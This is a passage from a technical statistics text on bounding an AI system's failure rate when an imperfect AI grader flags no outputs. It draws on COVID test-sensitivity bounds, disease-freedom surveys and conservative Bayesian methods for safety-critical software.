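By 6 April 2020, Illinois had tested about 0.5% of its population, and 19.5% of the tests were positive. If up to 40% of the negatives were wrong, another 32.2% of tested people could have been infected, for a total of 51.7%. Assuming that untested people were infected no more often than tested people, 51.7% is also the upper bound for the whole state. The lower bound is 0.1%, because almost all the infections might have been among the people tested. Without the assumption about untested people, the interval would have been more than 99 percentage points wide.

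Stoye kept the other assumptions but replaced the range for negative predictive value with a sensitivity range of 70% to 95%. A university had used the same range when planning to reopen its campus, and he considered it well supported by the medical literature of the time. The upper bound for Illinois is then 19.5% / 0.7 = 27.9%. The table compares the two sets of bounds on the infection rate for 6 April.

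| Place | Share of tests positive | Manski and Molinari: 60–90% of negatives correct | Stoye: sensitivity of 70–95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 19.5% | 0.1% to 51.7% | 0.1% to 27.9% |
| New York | 40.8% | 0.8% to 64.5% | 0.7% to 58.3% |
| Italy | 18.4% | 0.3% to 51.0% | 0.2% to 26.3% |

The difference mattered for estimates of how deadly the virus was. Some people were suggesting at the time that it killed roughly one in 1,000 of those it infected, about the same as influenza. When applied to Italian data up to 24 April, Stoye's range implies that at least 0.26% of infected people had died, which rules this out. The range for negative predictive value gives a lower bound of only 0.10%.

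Stoye objects that a range for negative predictive value already limits the infection rate. If as many as 40% of negatives may be wrong, the upper bound can't fall below 40%, however few tests are positive. If at least 10% of negatives are wrong, the lower bound can't reach zero even when every test is negative. Manski and Molinari mention in a footnote that an analyst could bound sensitivity instead.

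This objection is decisive when the grader flags nothing, because every output is then unflagged and the share of failures among unflagged outputs is the failure rate itself. An evaluator who assumed that 10% to 40% of unflagged outputs were failures would conclude that the system fails 10% to 40% of the time, without having learned anything from the 3,000 outputs. A loosely worded error rate can cause the same confusion. Manski and Molinari weren't sure whether experts who quoted a false-negative rate of at least 30% meant the share of infections that tests missed or the share of negative results that were wrong. Stoye replies that the technical definition is clear and that the study behind the figure measured the share of infections missed. A developer who reports that a grader has "a 10% miss rate" should specify whether this is the share of failures the grader missed or the share of unflagged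 outputs that are failures, because only the first can be used to set s_L.

Most of the width in the pandemic intervals came from uncertainty about untested people. Manski and Molinari note that with random testing, analysts could have assumed that tested and untested people had the same infection rate. The running example assumes a random sample, so only the grader's accuracy remains uncertain.

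### When the known failures are incomplete

A range for sensitivity can come from a validation study whose labels are imperfect. In *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, Obradović (2023) studied BinaxNOW, a rapid COVID-19 test that its manufacturer had compared with a more sensitive laboratory test. The laboratory test also misses some infections, so the comparison gives only what he calls "apparent" sensitivity.

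The manufacturer's final study tested 460 people with symptoms. The laboratory test was positive for 117 of them, and the rapid test detected 99 of those 117, an apparent sensitivity of 84.6%. Obradović assumes, based on two earlier studies, that the laboratory test has no false positives and detects 90% of infections. The 117 positives then imply 130 infections, so the laboratory test missed 13. The rapid test was positive for only five people with negative laboratory results, so it detected at most five of those 13. Its true sensitivity was therefore between 99/130 and 104/130, or 76.1% to 80%.

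This means that the rapid test missed 20% to 23.9% of infections, compared with the widely quoted figures of 15.4% from the final study and 8.3% from an interim analysis. Using data from an independent study, Obradović estimates that it missed 25.6% to 26.3% of infections in people with symptoms and 33.1% to 38.1% in people without. These intervals don't include sampling error. The 33.1% figure also depends on the assumption that the rapid test misses at least half of the infections that the laboratory test misses. He considers this plausible because both tests use swabs, usually from the same part of the body, and a swab may pick up no virus.

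People who confirm failures for an AI evaluation have the same role as the laboratory test. If they recognise only 90% of the system's failures, the other 10% can never appear in the validation set. Leaving sampling error aside, a grader that catches 80% of the failures people recognise has an overall sensitivity of 72% if it catches none of the failures they miss, and 82% if it catches all of them. If people recognise between 80% and 95% of failures, the evaluator should combine the intervals for every value in that range, as Obradović does for an uncertain laboratory test. The combined interval is 64% to 84%.

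The two-part method can then account for sampling error. If the grader catches 16 of 20 recognisable failures, the 97.5% lower limit on the share it catches is 56.3%. If reviewers recognise 90% of failures, s_L is 0.9 × 56.3% = 50.7%, and the two-part bound rises from 0.218% to 0.242%.

Obradović also shows that separate ranges for sensitivity and specificity can discard information. In the rapid-test study, the five people with a positive rapid test and a negative laboratory test were either infected or false positives of the rapid test. The more of them were infected, the higher both its sensitivity and its specificity must be. Its lowest possible sensitivity therefore occurs with its lowest possible specificity, so combining the lowest sensitivity with the highest specificity gives an infection rate that is too high. If a grader's error rates are linked in the same way, the range bound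 is still valid but not sharp, because it assumes both a sensitivity of s_L and no false flags.

### Ranges chosen to reduce average error

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* also restricts an AI grader's error rates to ranges, but uses those ranges to improve a point estimate of the failure rate. Its method combines a small sample of human-labelled outputs with a much larger sample that only the grader has labelled. It then uses maximum likelihood estimation to find the failure rate, sensitivity and false-flag rate that make all the labels most probable, while keeping the sensitivity and false-flag rate within 75% credible intervals. The intervals come from the human-labelled sample and uniform priors.

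The constraint stops a small sample from pushing the estimated error rates to implausible values. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, it reduced the mean squared error of the estimated failure rate by up to about 9% compared with the leading alternatives. A version that groups outputs by the grader's confidence and sets a separate range for each group reduced the mean squared error by more than 30% in some cases where human labels were scarce.

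Mean squared error is the variance of an estimate plus the square of its bias. A narrow range can lower this error by reducing the variance, even if it excludes the true sensitivity and so adds some bias. The paper analyses an extreme case in which the analyst fixes both error rates at slightly wrong values. The resulting bias remains however much data the analyst collects, but in a small sample the reduction in variance can outweigh it.

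A central 75% credible interval for sensitivity doesn't suit an upper bound for safety. After 16 catches in 20, the interval runs from 66.9% to 87.1%, leaving a 12.5% posterior probability that the true value is below 66.9%. Taking 66.9% as s_L gives a range bound of 0.149%, well below the two-part bound of 0.218%. But a grader with 60% sensitivity would produce an interval entirely above 60% in about one validation set in eight. With that risk added to the 5% error in the limit on q, the evaluator could claim only a little over 80% confidence for such a grader.

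Mean squared error also penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, whereas an upper bound mainly must not be too low. In the paper's analysis, a small mistake in the assumed false-flag rate biases the estimate (1 − p)/p times as much as an equal mistake in sensitivity, or 999 times as much when the failure rate p is one in 1,000. An accurate estimate of a rare failure rate therefore depends mostly on getting the false-flag rate right, but the range bound depends on sensitivity and not on the false-flag rate.

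The constrained method gives no upper bound for the running example's data. The evaluator collected the 20 known failures deliberately, so they don't show how often failures occur. The 3,000 unflagged outputs are most probable if the failure rate is zero, whatever the sensitivity, so the estimate is zero for any sensitivity range.

### Are the end points arbitrary?

The choice of 50% for s_L, instead of 40% or 60%, is open to question. The bound is inversely proportional to s_L, so an evaluator who is free to choose s_L can change the result substantially. The range also includes a sensitivity of 50% but excludes 49%, although hardly anyone's beliefs change so abruptly. Finally, the bound makes no use of evidence that some values within the range are more likely than others, such as 16 catches in 20, which makes a sensitivity of 80% much more plausible than 50%.

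The main reply is that readers can check a stated end point and adjust for it. A reader who thinks the grader might catch only 40% of failures can multiply the reported bound of 0.20% by 0.5/0.4 to get 0.25%, whereas changing a prior distribution would mean repeating the whole calculation. Stoye could criticize Manski and Molinari's range for negative predictive value because they had published its end points. He calculated that their range implied a sensitivity in New York of at most 60.7% on 16 March but at least 61.3% on 20 April. The test would have had to improve within those five weeks, which is possible, but he saw no reason to assume it.

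Analysts who avoid stating a range often make a stronger assumption. Treating the sensitivity as exactly 80%, for example, is the same as choosing a range with both ends at 80%. Obradović makes this argument about medical studies. He accepts that measuring the accuracy of a reference test seems to require another reference test, which leads to a regress. But the usual practice is to assume that the reference is perfect, which is harder to believe than a range. He also suggests ways out of the regress, such as laboratory samples of known content, autopsies and patients' responses to treatment. The corresponding evidence about AI graders is discussed later, along with how to justify a particular s_L.

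An analyst can also show how the bound changes under stronger assumptions. For Italy on 24 April, Stoye's upper bound on the infection rate is 16.9% if infected people were at least as likely to get tested as others. It falls to 9.4% if their odds of getting tested were at least twice as high, and to 5.1% if at least five times as high. He warns that the lower figures are less credible, and readers can use the bound from the strongest assumption they accept. For people who find a range too crude but don't want to commit to a single prior, he suggests a set of priors, which only partly specifies the distribution of sensitivity.

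Inspecting the lower bound s_L works less well if the evaluator picks it after seeing the result. An evaluator who needs to report a failure rate below 0.15% can work backwards to an s_L of 67% and then look for reasons to believe it. Readers can't detect this from the zero-flag result, so evaluators should fix s_L and write down their reasons before they run the test.

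## How fast the bound widens as plausible sensitivity falls

The upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/(ns), where n is the number of outputs graded and s is the grader's sensitivity, if known, or an assumed lower limit for it. The table applies the exact formula to 3,000 outputs with no flags. The last column gives the number of unflagged outputs needed to lower the bound to 0.1%.

| Sensitivity | Bound after 3,000 outputs | Outputs needed for a bound of 0.1% |
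|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.111% | 3,328 |
| 80% | 0.125% | 3,744 |
| 50% | 0.200% | 5,990 |
| 20% | 0.499% | 14,978 |
| 10% | 0.998% | 29,956 |
| 1% | 9.98% | 299,572 |

A fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% raises the bound by an eighth, but a fall from 20% to 10% doubles it. Two reviewers who disagree about whether a grader catches 85% or 95% of failures will therefore report bounds within 12% of each other. If they disagree about whether it catches 5% or 15%, one bound will be three times the other. For the same reason, improving a grader that is already good helps little. Raising sensitivity from 90% to 99% lowers the bound by 9%, which the evaluator could also achieve by grading 10% more outputs.

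Low sensitivities also have the most influence on the bound when the evaluator is unsure which value is right. Suppose a grader is equally likely to have a sensitivity of 90% or 10%. Using the mean sensitivity of 50% would give a bound of 0.20%. But averaging the probability of zero flags over the two possibilities gives a bound of 0.77%, much closer to the 0.998% bound for 10% sensitivity than to the 0.111% bound for 90%. If the system failed at a rate of 0.77%, a grader with 90% sensitivity would almost certainly flag something in 3,000 outputs, so nearly all of the 5% chance of zero flags comes from the possibility that sensitivity is 10%.

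### The lower tail of the distribution

With a continuous distribution, the bound depends on how much probability lies near zero sensitivity. For a Beta(a, b) distribution, the averaged probability of zero flags is approximately

[1/B(a, b)] × ∫ e^(−nps) × s^(a−1) × (1 − s)^(b−1) ds,

where the integral runs from 0 to 1 and B(a, b) is the constant that makes the density integrate to 1. When np is large, the exponential factor is negligible unless s is at most a few times 1/(np). For such small values of s, (1 − s)^(b−1) is close to 1 and drops out. Substituting u = nps then turns the integral into (np)^(−a) × Γ(a), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The result is

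averaged probability of zero flags ≈ [Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)] × (np)^(−a).

For a known sensitivity, the probability of zero flags falls exponentially as np grows, but here it falls only as a power of np. Writing δ for the allowed error, which is 0.05 at 95% confidence, and solving for p gives

p ≈ (1/n) × [Γ(a + b)/(Γ(b) × δ)]^(1/a).

The bound therefore grows as δ^(−1/a). Reducing the allowed error δ from 5% to 1% multiplies the bound by 5 if a is 1 and by 25 if a is 0.5. With a known sensitivity, the same change multiplies it by only about 1.5.

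The table gives the number to divide by n to get the bound. It uses exact averages instead of the approximation, and the cut version of the posterior, in which zero flags do not change the distribution of s.

| Distribution of sensitivity | Evidence it could represent | Multiplier at 95% | Multiplier at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | A perfect grader | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Beta(17, 5) | Uniform prior, 16 of 20 caught | 4.0 | 6.2 |
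| Beta(2, 1) | Uniform prior, 1 of 1 caught | 6.3 | 14 |
| Beta(2, 5) | Uniform prior, 1 of 5 caught | 20 | 51 |
| Beta(1, 1) | Uniform prior, no validation | 20 | 100 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Jeffreys prior, no validation | 128 | 3,184 |

People use both the uniform and Jeffreys priors to represent ignorance, and both have a mean sensitivity of 50%, but their bounds differ by a factor of 6 at 95% confidence and 32 at 99%. They differ because the Jeffreys prior gives more probability to very poor graders, with a 6.4% chance that sensitivity is below 1%, compared with 1% under the uniform prior. With 3,000 outputs, the Jeffreys prior gives no bound at 99% confidence, because even a system that failed every time would get zero flags slightly more than 1% of the time.

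Because each catch raises a by one, a single catch can reduce the multiplier from 20 to 6.3. Catching one of five leaves the 95% multiplier at about 20, since the four misses are evidence of a poor grader, but it halves the 99% multiplier because the catch makes sensitivities very close to zero much less plausible. For Beta(17, 5), the tail is so thin that the power law has no practical effect at either confidence level. The approximate formula doesn't apply there and would give a 95% multiplier of 14 instead of 4.0.

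With a uniform prior on p and no validation, the full posterior lowers the exponent of a uniform distribution from 1 to 0. This is why that combination gave a bound of 65% in the running example.

A thin tail can also be misleading if the 20 known failures don't resemble this system's failures. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 5% chance of this, and in that case would know nothing about the grader's sensitivity. The distribution for s is then a mixture of 95% Beta(17, 5) and 5% uniform. In the running example, the bound rises from 0.13% to 0.14% at 95% confidence, from 0.21% to 0.25% at 99%, and from 0.31% to 1.7% at 99.9%, so this small doubt matters much more when the evaluator wants to be nearly certain.

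### Sample sizes for disease freedom

Uncertain sensitivity is also a problem in veterinary surveys meant to show that animals are free of an infection. The formulas Stevenson lists for detecting a disease all allow for imperfect sensitivity, but survey designers often treat the sensitivity as known. Johnson, Christensen and colleagues (2004), in *Sample Size Calculations for Surveys to Substantiate Freedom of Populations*, instead put prior distributions on sensitivity and specificity. They compared their sample sizes with Cameron and Baldock's, using foot-and-mouth disease as an example.

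Green's *A new web application for determining sample size in freedom-from-disease testing* repeats the example with beta distributions and nearly exact calculations. The herd has 265 animals, of which about 30% would be infected if the disease were present. The test's sensitivity has a mean of 93.8% and its specificity a mean of 97.1%. Green's method requires a sample of 19 animals, compared with 18 in the 2004 paper, and both allow up to two positives. Green found that uncertainty about sensitivity has about the same effect as a modest drop in sensitivity, and that uncertainty about specificity affects the sample size much more.

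Green's result is reassuring because his starting distribution for sensitivity, Beta(68.74, 4.57), puts almost no probability on a poor test. If the test gave no false positives and the infection were rare in a large population, this much uncertainty would increase the required sample size by only about 0.1%. Even if the distribution had the same mean but reflected only three tests' worth of evidence, the smallest amount Green considers, the increase would be about 4%, because a high mean keeps most of the probability near 100%. An evaluator who has never validated a grader has no reason to start from a mean of 93.8%. Under a uniform distribution, the required sample is 3.3 times as large as for a sensitivity known to be 50%, and 11 times as large at 99% confidence.

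For a more cautious plan, Green suggests treating a low percentile of the sensitivity distribution, such as the 5th, as the known sensitivity. The 5th percentile of Beta(17, 5) is 61.6%, which raises the bound in the running example from 0.132% to 0.162%. This is now a range bound instead of an average over graders. Its lower limit on sensitivity has a 5% posterior probability of being too high, in addition to the 5% allowed for chance in the test.

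Anyone surveying a whole region also has to choose between visiting more herds and testing more animals per herd. Johnson, Branscum and Gardner (2006), in *Sample Size Calculations for Disease Freedom and Prevalence Estimation Surveys*, model infection both among herds and within them, and allow for uncertain test accuracy. Their method finds combinations of herds and animals per herd that give a high predicted probability of detecting the infection if too many herds have it. An AI evaluator whose prompts come in families faces the same choice between more families and more prompts per family.

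### A grader that may be blind

A grader may also detect none of a system's failures. A software fault might send it empty text, or all the failures might be of a kind that it cannot recognise. Suppose the grader is blind in this sense with probability e, and otherwise has a sensitivity of 80%. A blind grader always returns zero flags, so the averaged probability of zero flags is

e + (1 − e) × e^(−0.8np),

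where the e in the exponential is the usual constant 2.718. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = ln[(1 − e)/(0.05 − e)] / (0.8n).

For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05.

| Probability that the grader is blind | 95% bound after 3,000 outputs | 99% bound after 3,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.125% | 0.192% |
| 0.5% | 0.129% | 0.221% |
| 1% | 0.134% | None below 100% |
| 3% | 0.162% | None below 100% |
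| 4.9% | 0.286% | None below 100% |
| 5% or more | None below 100% | None below 100% |

As the probability that the grader is blind increases, the bound rises slowly at first, then disappears when that probability reaches the allowed error, here 5%. At that point, even a system that failed on every output would get zero flags at least 5% of the time. More unflagged outputs don't help, because a blind grader flags nothing whether it checks 3,000 outputs or three million. When the probability of blindness is below the allowed error, the bound still falls in proportion to 1/n as the number of unflagged outputs, n, grows. But an evaluator who believes the grader has a 2% chance of being blind can never claim more than 98% confidence.

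If the grader has a 10% chance of catching only 1% of failures and a 90% chance of catching 80%, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 2.3%. That is about 18 times the bound for a sensitivity known to be 80%, but grading ten times as many outputs would reduce it to 0.23%. If the grader instead had a 10% chance of catching no failures at all, no number of outputs would give a 95% bound below 100%.

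Zero flags can raise the odds that a system never fails, as opposed to failing at a given rate, by a factor of at most 1/e, where e is again the probability of blindness. If that probability is 1%, the limit is 100. For a system that fails once in 1,000 outputs, after about 5,700 outputs blindness becomes a more likely explanation for zero flags than luck. Further unflagged outputs then add very little evidence against that failure rate.

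In some comparisons, more unflagged outputs weaken the evidence for a lower failure rate. Suppose the failure rate is either 0.02% or 0.2%, and the grader again has a 1% chance of being blind. Zero flags in 3,000 outputs shift the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of 34. The factor peaks at about 46 after some 4,250 outputs, then falls to 1.8 after 30,000. At either failure rate, a working grader should have flagged something in 30,000 outputs. The most likely explanation is that the grader is blind, in which case the result is no evidence about which rate is correct.

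*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues) describes the same effect in police line-ups. In its model, a witness identifies a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time, but if the police have run the line-up badly, witnesses choose the suspect 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start and there is a 1% chance of a bad line-up, the probability of guilt never reaches 95%, however many witnesses agree. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is bad, the probability of guilt peaks at five unanimous witnesses and is lower with ten than with three. These figures depend on the assumption that a bad line-up affects every witness.

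Unflagged outputs can make an evaluator less confident that the failure rate is low. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, model software tests in which an "oracle" decides whether each run was correct. The oracle detects every failure unless it is faulty, in which case it detects none. In one example, an expert is initially 99.6% confident that the software fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. After 17,921 tests with no failures detected, the expert's confidence falls to 66.8%, while the probability that the oracle is faulty rises from 0.6% to 47%.

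Confidence falls in this example because the expert believes that a faulty oracle and unreliable software tend to occur together, as a faulty specification can cause both. If the failure rate and the grader's sensitivity were independent, zero flags could at worst leave the evaluator's confidence unchanged from the prior. Littlewood and Wright found such cases by numerical search and do not claim that real experts hold these beliefs. An AI evaluator might hold a similar belief, though, if the same misunderstanding of the task could affect both the system's training and the grader's instructions.

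Testing the grader on known failures can tighten the bound when additional unflagged outputs cannot. If the grader catches even one of a system's failures, its sensitivity to that system's failures is not zero. In the running example, the 16 catches show that the grader can recognise failures like those in the validation set. The remaining value of e is the probability that this system's failures are all of another kind, or that something went wrong only in the main test.

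### Dividing a budget between outputs and known failures

An evaluator with more money to spend can grade more outputs or collect more known failures. The table shows how each would change the two-part bound if the 5% error is split equally and the grader still catches 80% of known failures as the validation set grows.

| Outputs graded, none flagged | 16 of 20 caught | 80 of 100 caught | Unlimited validation, 80% caught |
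|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.218% | 0.174% | 0.154% |
| 6,000 | 0.109% | 0.087% | 0.077% |
| 30,000 | 0.0218% | 0.0174% | 0.0154% |

Doubling the number of outputs halves the bound, whatever the size of the validation set. Increasing the validation set from 20 cases to 100 lowers the bound by only a fifth, and with 3,000 outputs, no amount of further validation can bring it below 0.154%. To reach a bound of 0.1%, the evaluator would need about 6,550 unflagged outputs with 20 validation cases, 5,210 with 100 and 4,610 with unlimited validation.

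The 80 extra known failures lower the bound as much as about 770 extra outputs would, so adding them is the better choice only if finding and confirming one failure costs less than about ten times as much as generating and grading one output. Because people usually have to confirm known failures, while grading is automatic, the evaluator should often begin by grading more outputs. But adding the 80 failures lowers the bound by the same proportion at any n, so they replace more outputs as n grows. After 30,000 outputs, they would replace about 7,700 more, or nearly a hundred each.

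Adding known failures to the validation set lowers the bound most when the set is small. Going from 16 of 20 caught to 20 of 25 lowers it by 5%, so with 3,000 outputs, each added failure lowers the bound as much as about 32 more unflagged outputs would. Going from 80 of 100 to 100 of 125 lowers it by only 1.5%, so each added failure has the effect of about two more outputs.

Extra validation tightens the bound more when the grader is poor. If the grader had caught only 4 of 20 known failures, the lower limit on sensitivity would be 5.7% and the bound 2.1%. Catching 20 of 100 would raise the lower limit to 12.7% and cut the bound by more than half, to 0.97%. The catch rate is 20% in both cases, but with the smaller set the evaluator can't rule out the low sensitivities where 1/s is steepest. Unlimited validation at the same catch rate would lower the bound to 0.61%.

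Larremore, Fosdick and colleagues (2022) studied a similar choice for antibody surveys in *Optimizing prevalence estimates for a novel pathogen by reducing uncertainty*. They had 1,000 tests to divide between the survey and validation, with a suspected prevalence of 15%, sensitivity of 93% and specificity of 98%. The prevalence estimate was most precise when about a third of the tests went to validation, with at least twice as many used on known negative samples as on known positive ones. They recommend prioritizing specificity whenever prevalence is low.

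Their recommendation is meant to give a short interval around the prevalence, not a low upper bound. In another of their examples, 75 of 500 people tested positive. Increasing the number of validation tests from 100 to 200 narrowed the 95% interval from 5.4–18.2% to 8.4–18.0%. Nearly all of the improvement was at the lower end, because better evidence of specificity made it less plausible that false positives explained most of the 75. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing 200 human labels also gave shorter intervals than an even split in their simulations. But when the grader flags nothing, the validation budget should go to known failures.

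With 3,000 outputs and unlimited validation, the 4%/1% split lowers the bound from 0.154% to 0.134%, and giving nearly all of the error to the limit on q brings it close to 0.125%. Lowering the bound further requires grading more outputs or using a more sensitive grader.

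## Why the methods give different bounds from the same data

In the running example, the highest of the four upper bounds on the true failure rate is about 1.7 times the lowest. All four assume that the 3,000 outputs are independent and come from the distribution of interest, but they use different assumptions about the grader's sensitivity, s.

| Method | Bound | Assumption about sensitivity | Guarantee | What would make it wrong |
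|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known sensitivity | 0.125% | s is exactly 80% | At least 95% coverage | True s below 80% |
| Averaged | 0.132% | A uniform prior, which 16 catches in 20 turn into Beta(17, 5) | Coverage of 95% on average over graders with that distribution | A prior that gives poor graders too little weight, or known failures that are unusually easy to catch |
| Range, s_L = 50% | 0.20% | s is at least 50% | At least 95% coverage at every s in the range | True s below 50% |
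| Two-part, equal split | 0.218% | The known failures are a random sample of the system's failures | At least 95% coverage at every s, counting chance in both samples | Known failures that are unusually easy to catch |

### Where the gap comes from

The averaging method weights each sensitivity by its probability. At a failure rate of 0.132%, a grader with 56.3% sensitivity would flag nothing 11% of the time, well over 5%. But under Beta(17, 5), the probability of a sensitivity of 56.3% or less is only 1.7%, and higher sensitivities bring the average chance of zero flags down to 5%. The range and two-part bounds must hold at the lowest sensitivity they allow, however improbable it is.

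The two-part bound is 1.65 times the averaged bound. It divides by a sensitivity of 56.3% instead of the mean of 77.3%, which raises it by a factor of 1.37, and it uses a stricter confidence limit on the detected rate, which raises it by a further factor of 1.23. The ratio is slightly less than the product of these factors because averaging over sensitivity raises the other bound by about 2%. None of these effects depends on the number of outputs, so the ratio would still be 1.65 after three million unflagged outputs.

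The same pattern occurs in economic models where the data determine only a set of possible parameter values. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) explains that the likelihood is flat over such a set, so the data never update the prior within it. Here the zero flags are informative about the product ps of the failure rate p and the grader's sensitivity s, and only the validation set and the prior can separate the two. *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2022) reports a 2012 result by Moon and Schorfheide that Bayesian credible sets in these models are too small by the frequentist standard.

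### When the evaluator knows only part of the distribution

An evaluator may be unable to state a whole distribution for s but still believe that the probability that s is below s_L is at most e. Many distributions satisfy this condition, and a cautious evaluator wants the highest bound that any of them gives.

For a given failure rate p, the probability of zero flags is about exp(−nps), which falls as s rises. The average is therefore highest when every sensitivity is as low as the condition permits. The worst distribution puts probability e at zero sensitivity, where the grader never flags anything, and the rest at s_L. The averaged probability of zero flags is then

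e + (1 − e) × exp(−n p s_L).

Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = ln[(1 − e)/(0.05 − e)] / (n s_L),

which is the formula for a possibly blind grader with s_L in place of 80%.

If s_L is 56.3% and e is 2.5%, the bound is ln 39 / (3,000 × 0.563) = 0.217%, almost the same as the two-part bound of 0.218%. The two-part bound is very nearly ln[1/(0.05 − e)] / (n s_L), which here gives the same expression with 40 in place of 39. Averaging and the two-part method therefore differ in how much of the distribution for s they use, with averaging using all of it and the two-part method using a single point.

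An evaluator can get intermediate bounds by accepting only part of the Beta(17, 5) distribution for sensitivity. If the evaluator accepts only that sensitivity has a 0.36% chance of being below 50%, the worst distribution consistent with this gives a bound of 0.204%. If the evaluator also accepts the median, about 78%, the bound falls to 0.172%. Accepting more points on the distribution would lower the bound towards the averaged bound of 0.132%.

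The 0.217% bound uses no prior on p. If the evaluator combined the same worst-case distribution for s with a uniform prior on p and updated both on the zero flags, the probability that the grader detects no failures would rise from 2.5% to 98%, and the upper bound on p would be about 95%.

### Why a confidence limit is not a probability

The 2.5% in the two-part method, like any confidence level, describes how the procedure performs over repeated samples. It is not the probability that this grader's sensitivity is below 56.3%, which depends on a prior.

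The two agree if the prior density is proportional to 1/s. According to *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), the exact lower limit after k catches in m cases is a percentile of the Beta(k, m − k + 1) distribution, which is Beta(16, 5) here. Only this prior makes that distribution the posterior. It puts so much weight near zero that its total weight is infinite, and few people would choose it to describe their beliefs about graders.

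With other priors, the probability can be much higher. Suppose 90% of the graders an evaluator might have picked catch half of all failures and the other 10% catch 80%. If the chosen grader catches 16 of 20 failures, there is still a 16% chance that it is one of those that catch only half. An evaluator who knew only that sensitivity had a 16% chance of being below 56.3% could not get a 95% bound from the worst-case formula, because e would exceed 5%. The two-part bound's guarantee still holds in this population.

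According to *Safe Probability* (2016), when people treat a distribution built from confidence limits as if it were a posterior, statements about how often the intervals cover the true value remain correct, but decisions based on the distribution may be unsound.

### Sets of priors

Checking a whole set of priors comes from robust Bayesian analysis, which *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) traces to independent work by Box and Huber. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) quotes the statistician James Berger's reason for doing this, which is that nobody can state a prior exactly, especially in a finite amount of time. One standard way to build such a set, called contamination, gives the stated prior a weight of 1 − e and gives the remaining weight e to any distribution in a chosen class.

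If the evaluator keeps Beta(17, 5) with 98% probability and lets the other 2% follow any distribution, the worst case puts that 2% at zero sensitivity, and the bound rises from 0.132% to 0.154%. If 5% is left open instead, there is no bound. When that 5% was uniform, the bound was only 0.14%, because the uniform shape carries a hidden assumption that very low sensitivities are improbable. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* warns that fixing the form of the priors means making strong claims about their tails, which limited knowledge can't justify.

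### Conservative Bayesian inference

Researchers at City, University of London, applied the same idea to safety-critical software, such as the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. This software may go through thousands of tests without a failure. In their method, conservative Bayesian inference, an expert gives one or two probabilities about the failure rate, and the researchers find the least favourable prior consistent with those probabilities.

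In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) consider an expert who is 99% confident that a program fails on fewer than one demand in 2,000. Before any testing, the remaining 1% of probability could all be on the program failing every time, so the probability of failure on the next demand could be as high as 1.05%. After 50 demands without a failure, the worst case drops to 0.057%, because a program that always failed could not have passed. However long testing continues, the worst case cannot fall below 0.05%, the expert's original one in 2,000.

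*Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, by Strigini and Povyakalo, combines failure-free testing with a probability that the program has no faults. Assigning such a probability can remove the floor. Bishop and colleagues think experts could do so for a simple program with some formal verification, but it would be hard to defend for a language model.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, derive the worst case for an upper bound. Suppose an assessor has probability θ that the failure rate is at most g, an engineering goal. After n trials without a failure, the lowest posterior probability that the rate is at most p, for any p above g, is

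θ(1 − g)^n / [θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

The worst prior puts all its probability on two failure rates. It puts the favourable probability θ on g, the acceptable rate at which a clean record is least likely. It puts the rest on a rate just above p, because a clean record is more likely there than at any other unacceptable rate.

Their example is a self-driving car whose developers aim to make it 100 times safer than human drivers, who had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013. An assessor who is 90% sure that the developers have succeeded starts with odds of 9 to 1. To be 95% sure that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, the assessor needs odds of 19 to 1, so testing has to improve the odds by a factor of only 2.1. That takes 69 million miles without a fatality. With a prior confidence of 10%, the odds have to improve by a factor of 171, which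 takes 476 million miles. The classical confidence calculation, which ignores the prior, requires 275 million miles. A worst-case analysis can therefore require less testing than the classical one if the assessor has good reasons for high prior confidence.

The theorem also applies to a grader of known sensitivity s if ns replaces n. Suppose the evaluator in the running example is 90% sure that the system fails at most once in 10,000 outputs, and s is exactly 80%. The worst-case bound is then 0.041%. With only 10% prior confidence, it is 0.224%.

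These methods normally assume that the assessor recognises every failure. Bishop and colleagues, for example, require a perfect oracle. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, also leave uncertain labels out of their model, though they allow for records that don't give the type of each failure. Littlewood and Wright's model of a faulty oracle is an exception.

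The theorem can also incorporate partial knowledge of the grader. Suppose we still have 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000, and there is a 2.5% chance that the grader's sensitivity is below 56.3%. If these two beliefs may depend on each other in any way, the worst case pairs a grader that detects nothing with a system that fails often, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.119%. There would be no 95% bound if the chance of low sensitivity were above about 3.5%, or if the prior confidence were only 10%.

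The worst prior for one question may not be the worst for another, as both Bishop and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues stress. An assessor who finds the worst prior for an upper bound and then uses it to calculate the expected failure rate can get an answer that is too optimistic, so the worst prior has to be found separately for each quantity.

### Arguments about averaging

Averaging uses all the validation evidence, whereas a range bound doesn't account for how likely each sensitivity in its range is. Zhao and colleagues object that a complete prior also adds assumptions that nobody has justified, and that these can dominate the result when a test finds few failures or none. This objection matters little in the running example. The averaged bound is 0.130% with the Jeffreys prior for s and 0.132% with the uniform prior, so with 20 known failures, the prior on s has little effect on the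 bound.

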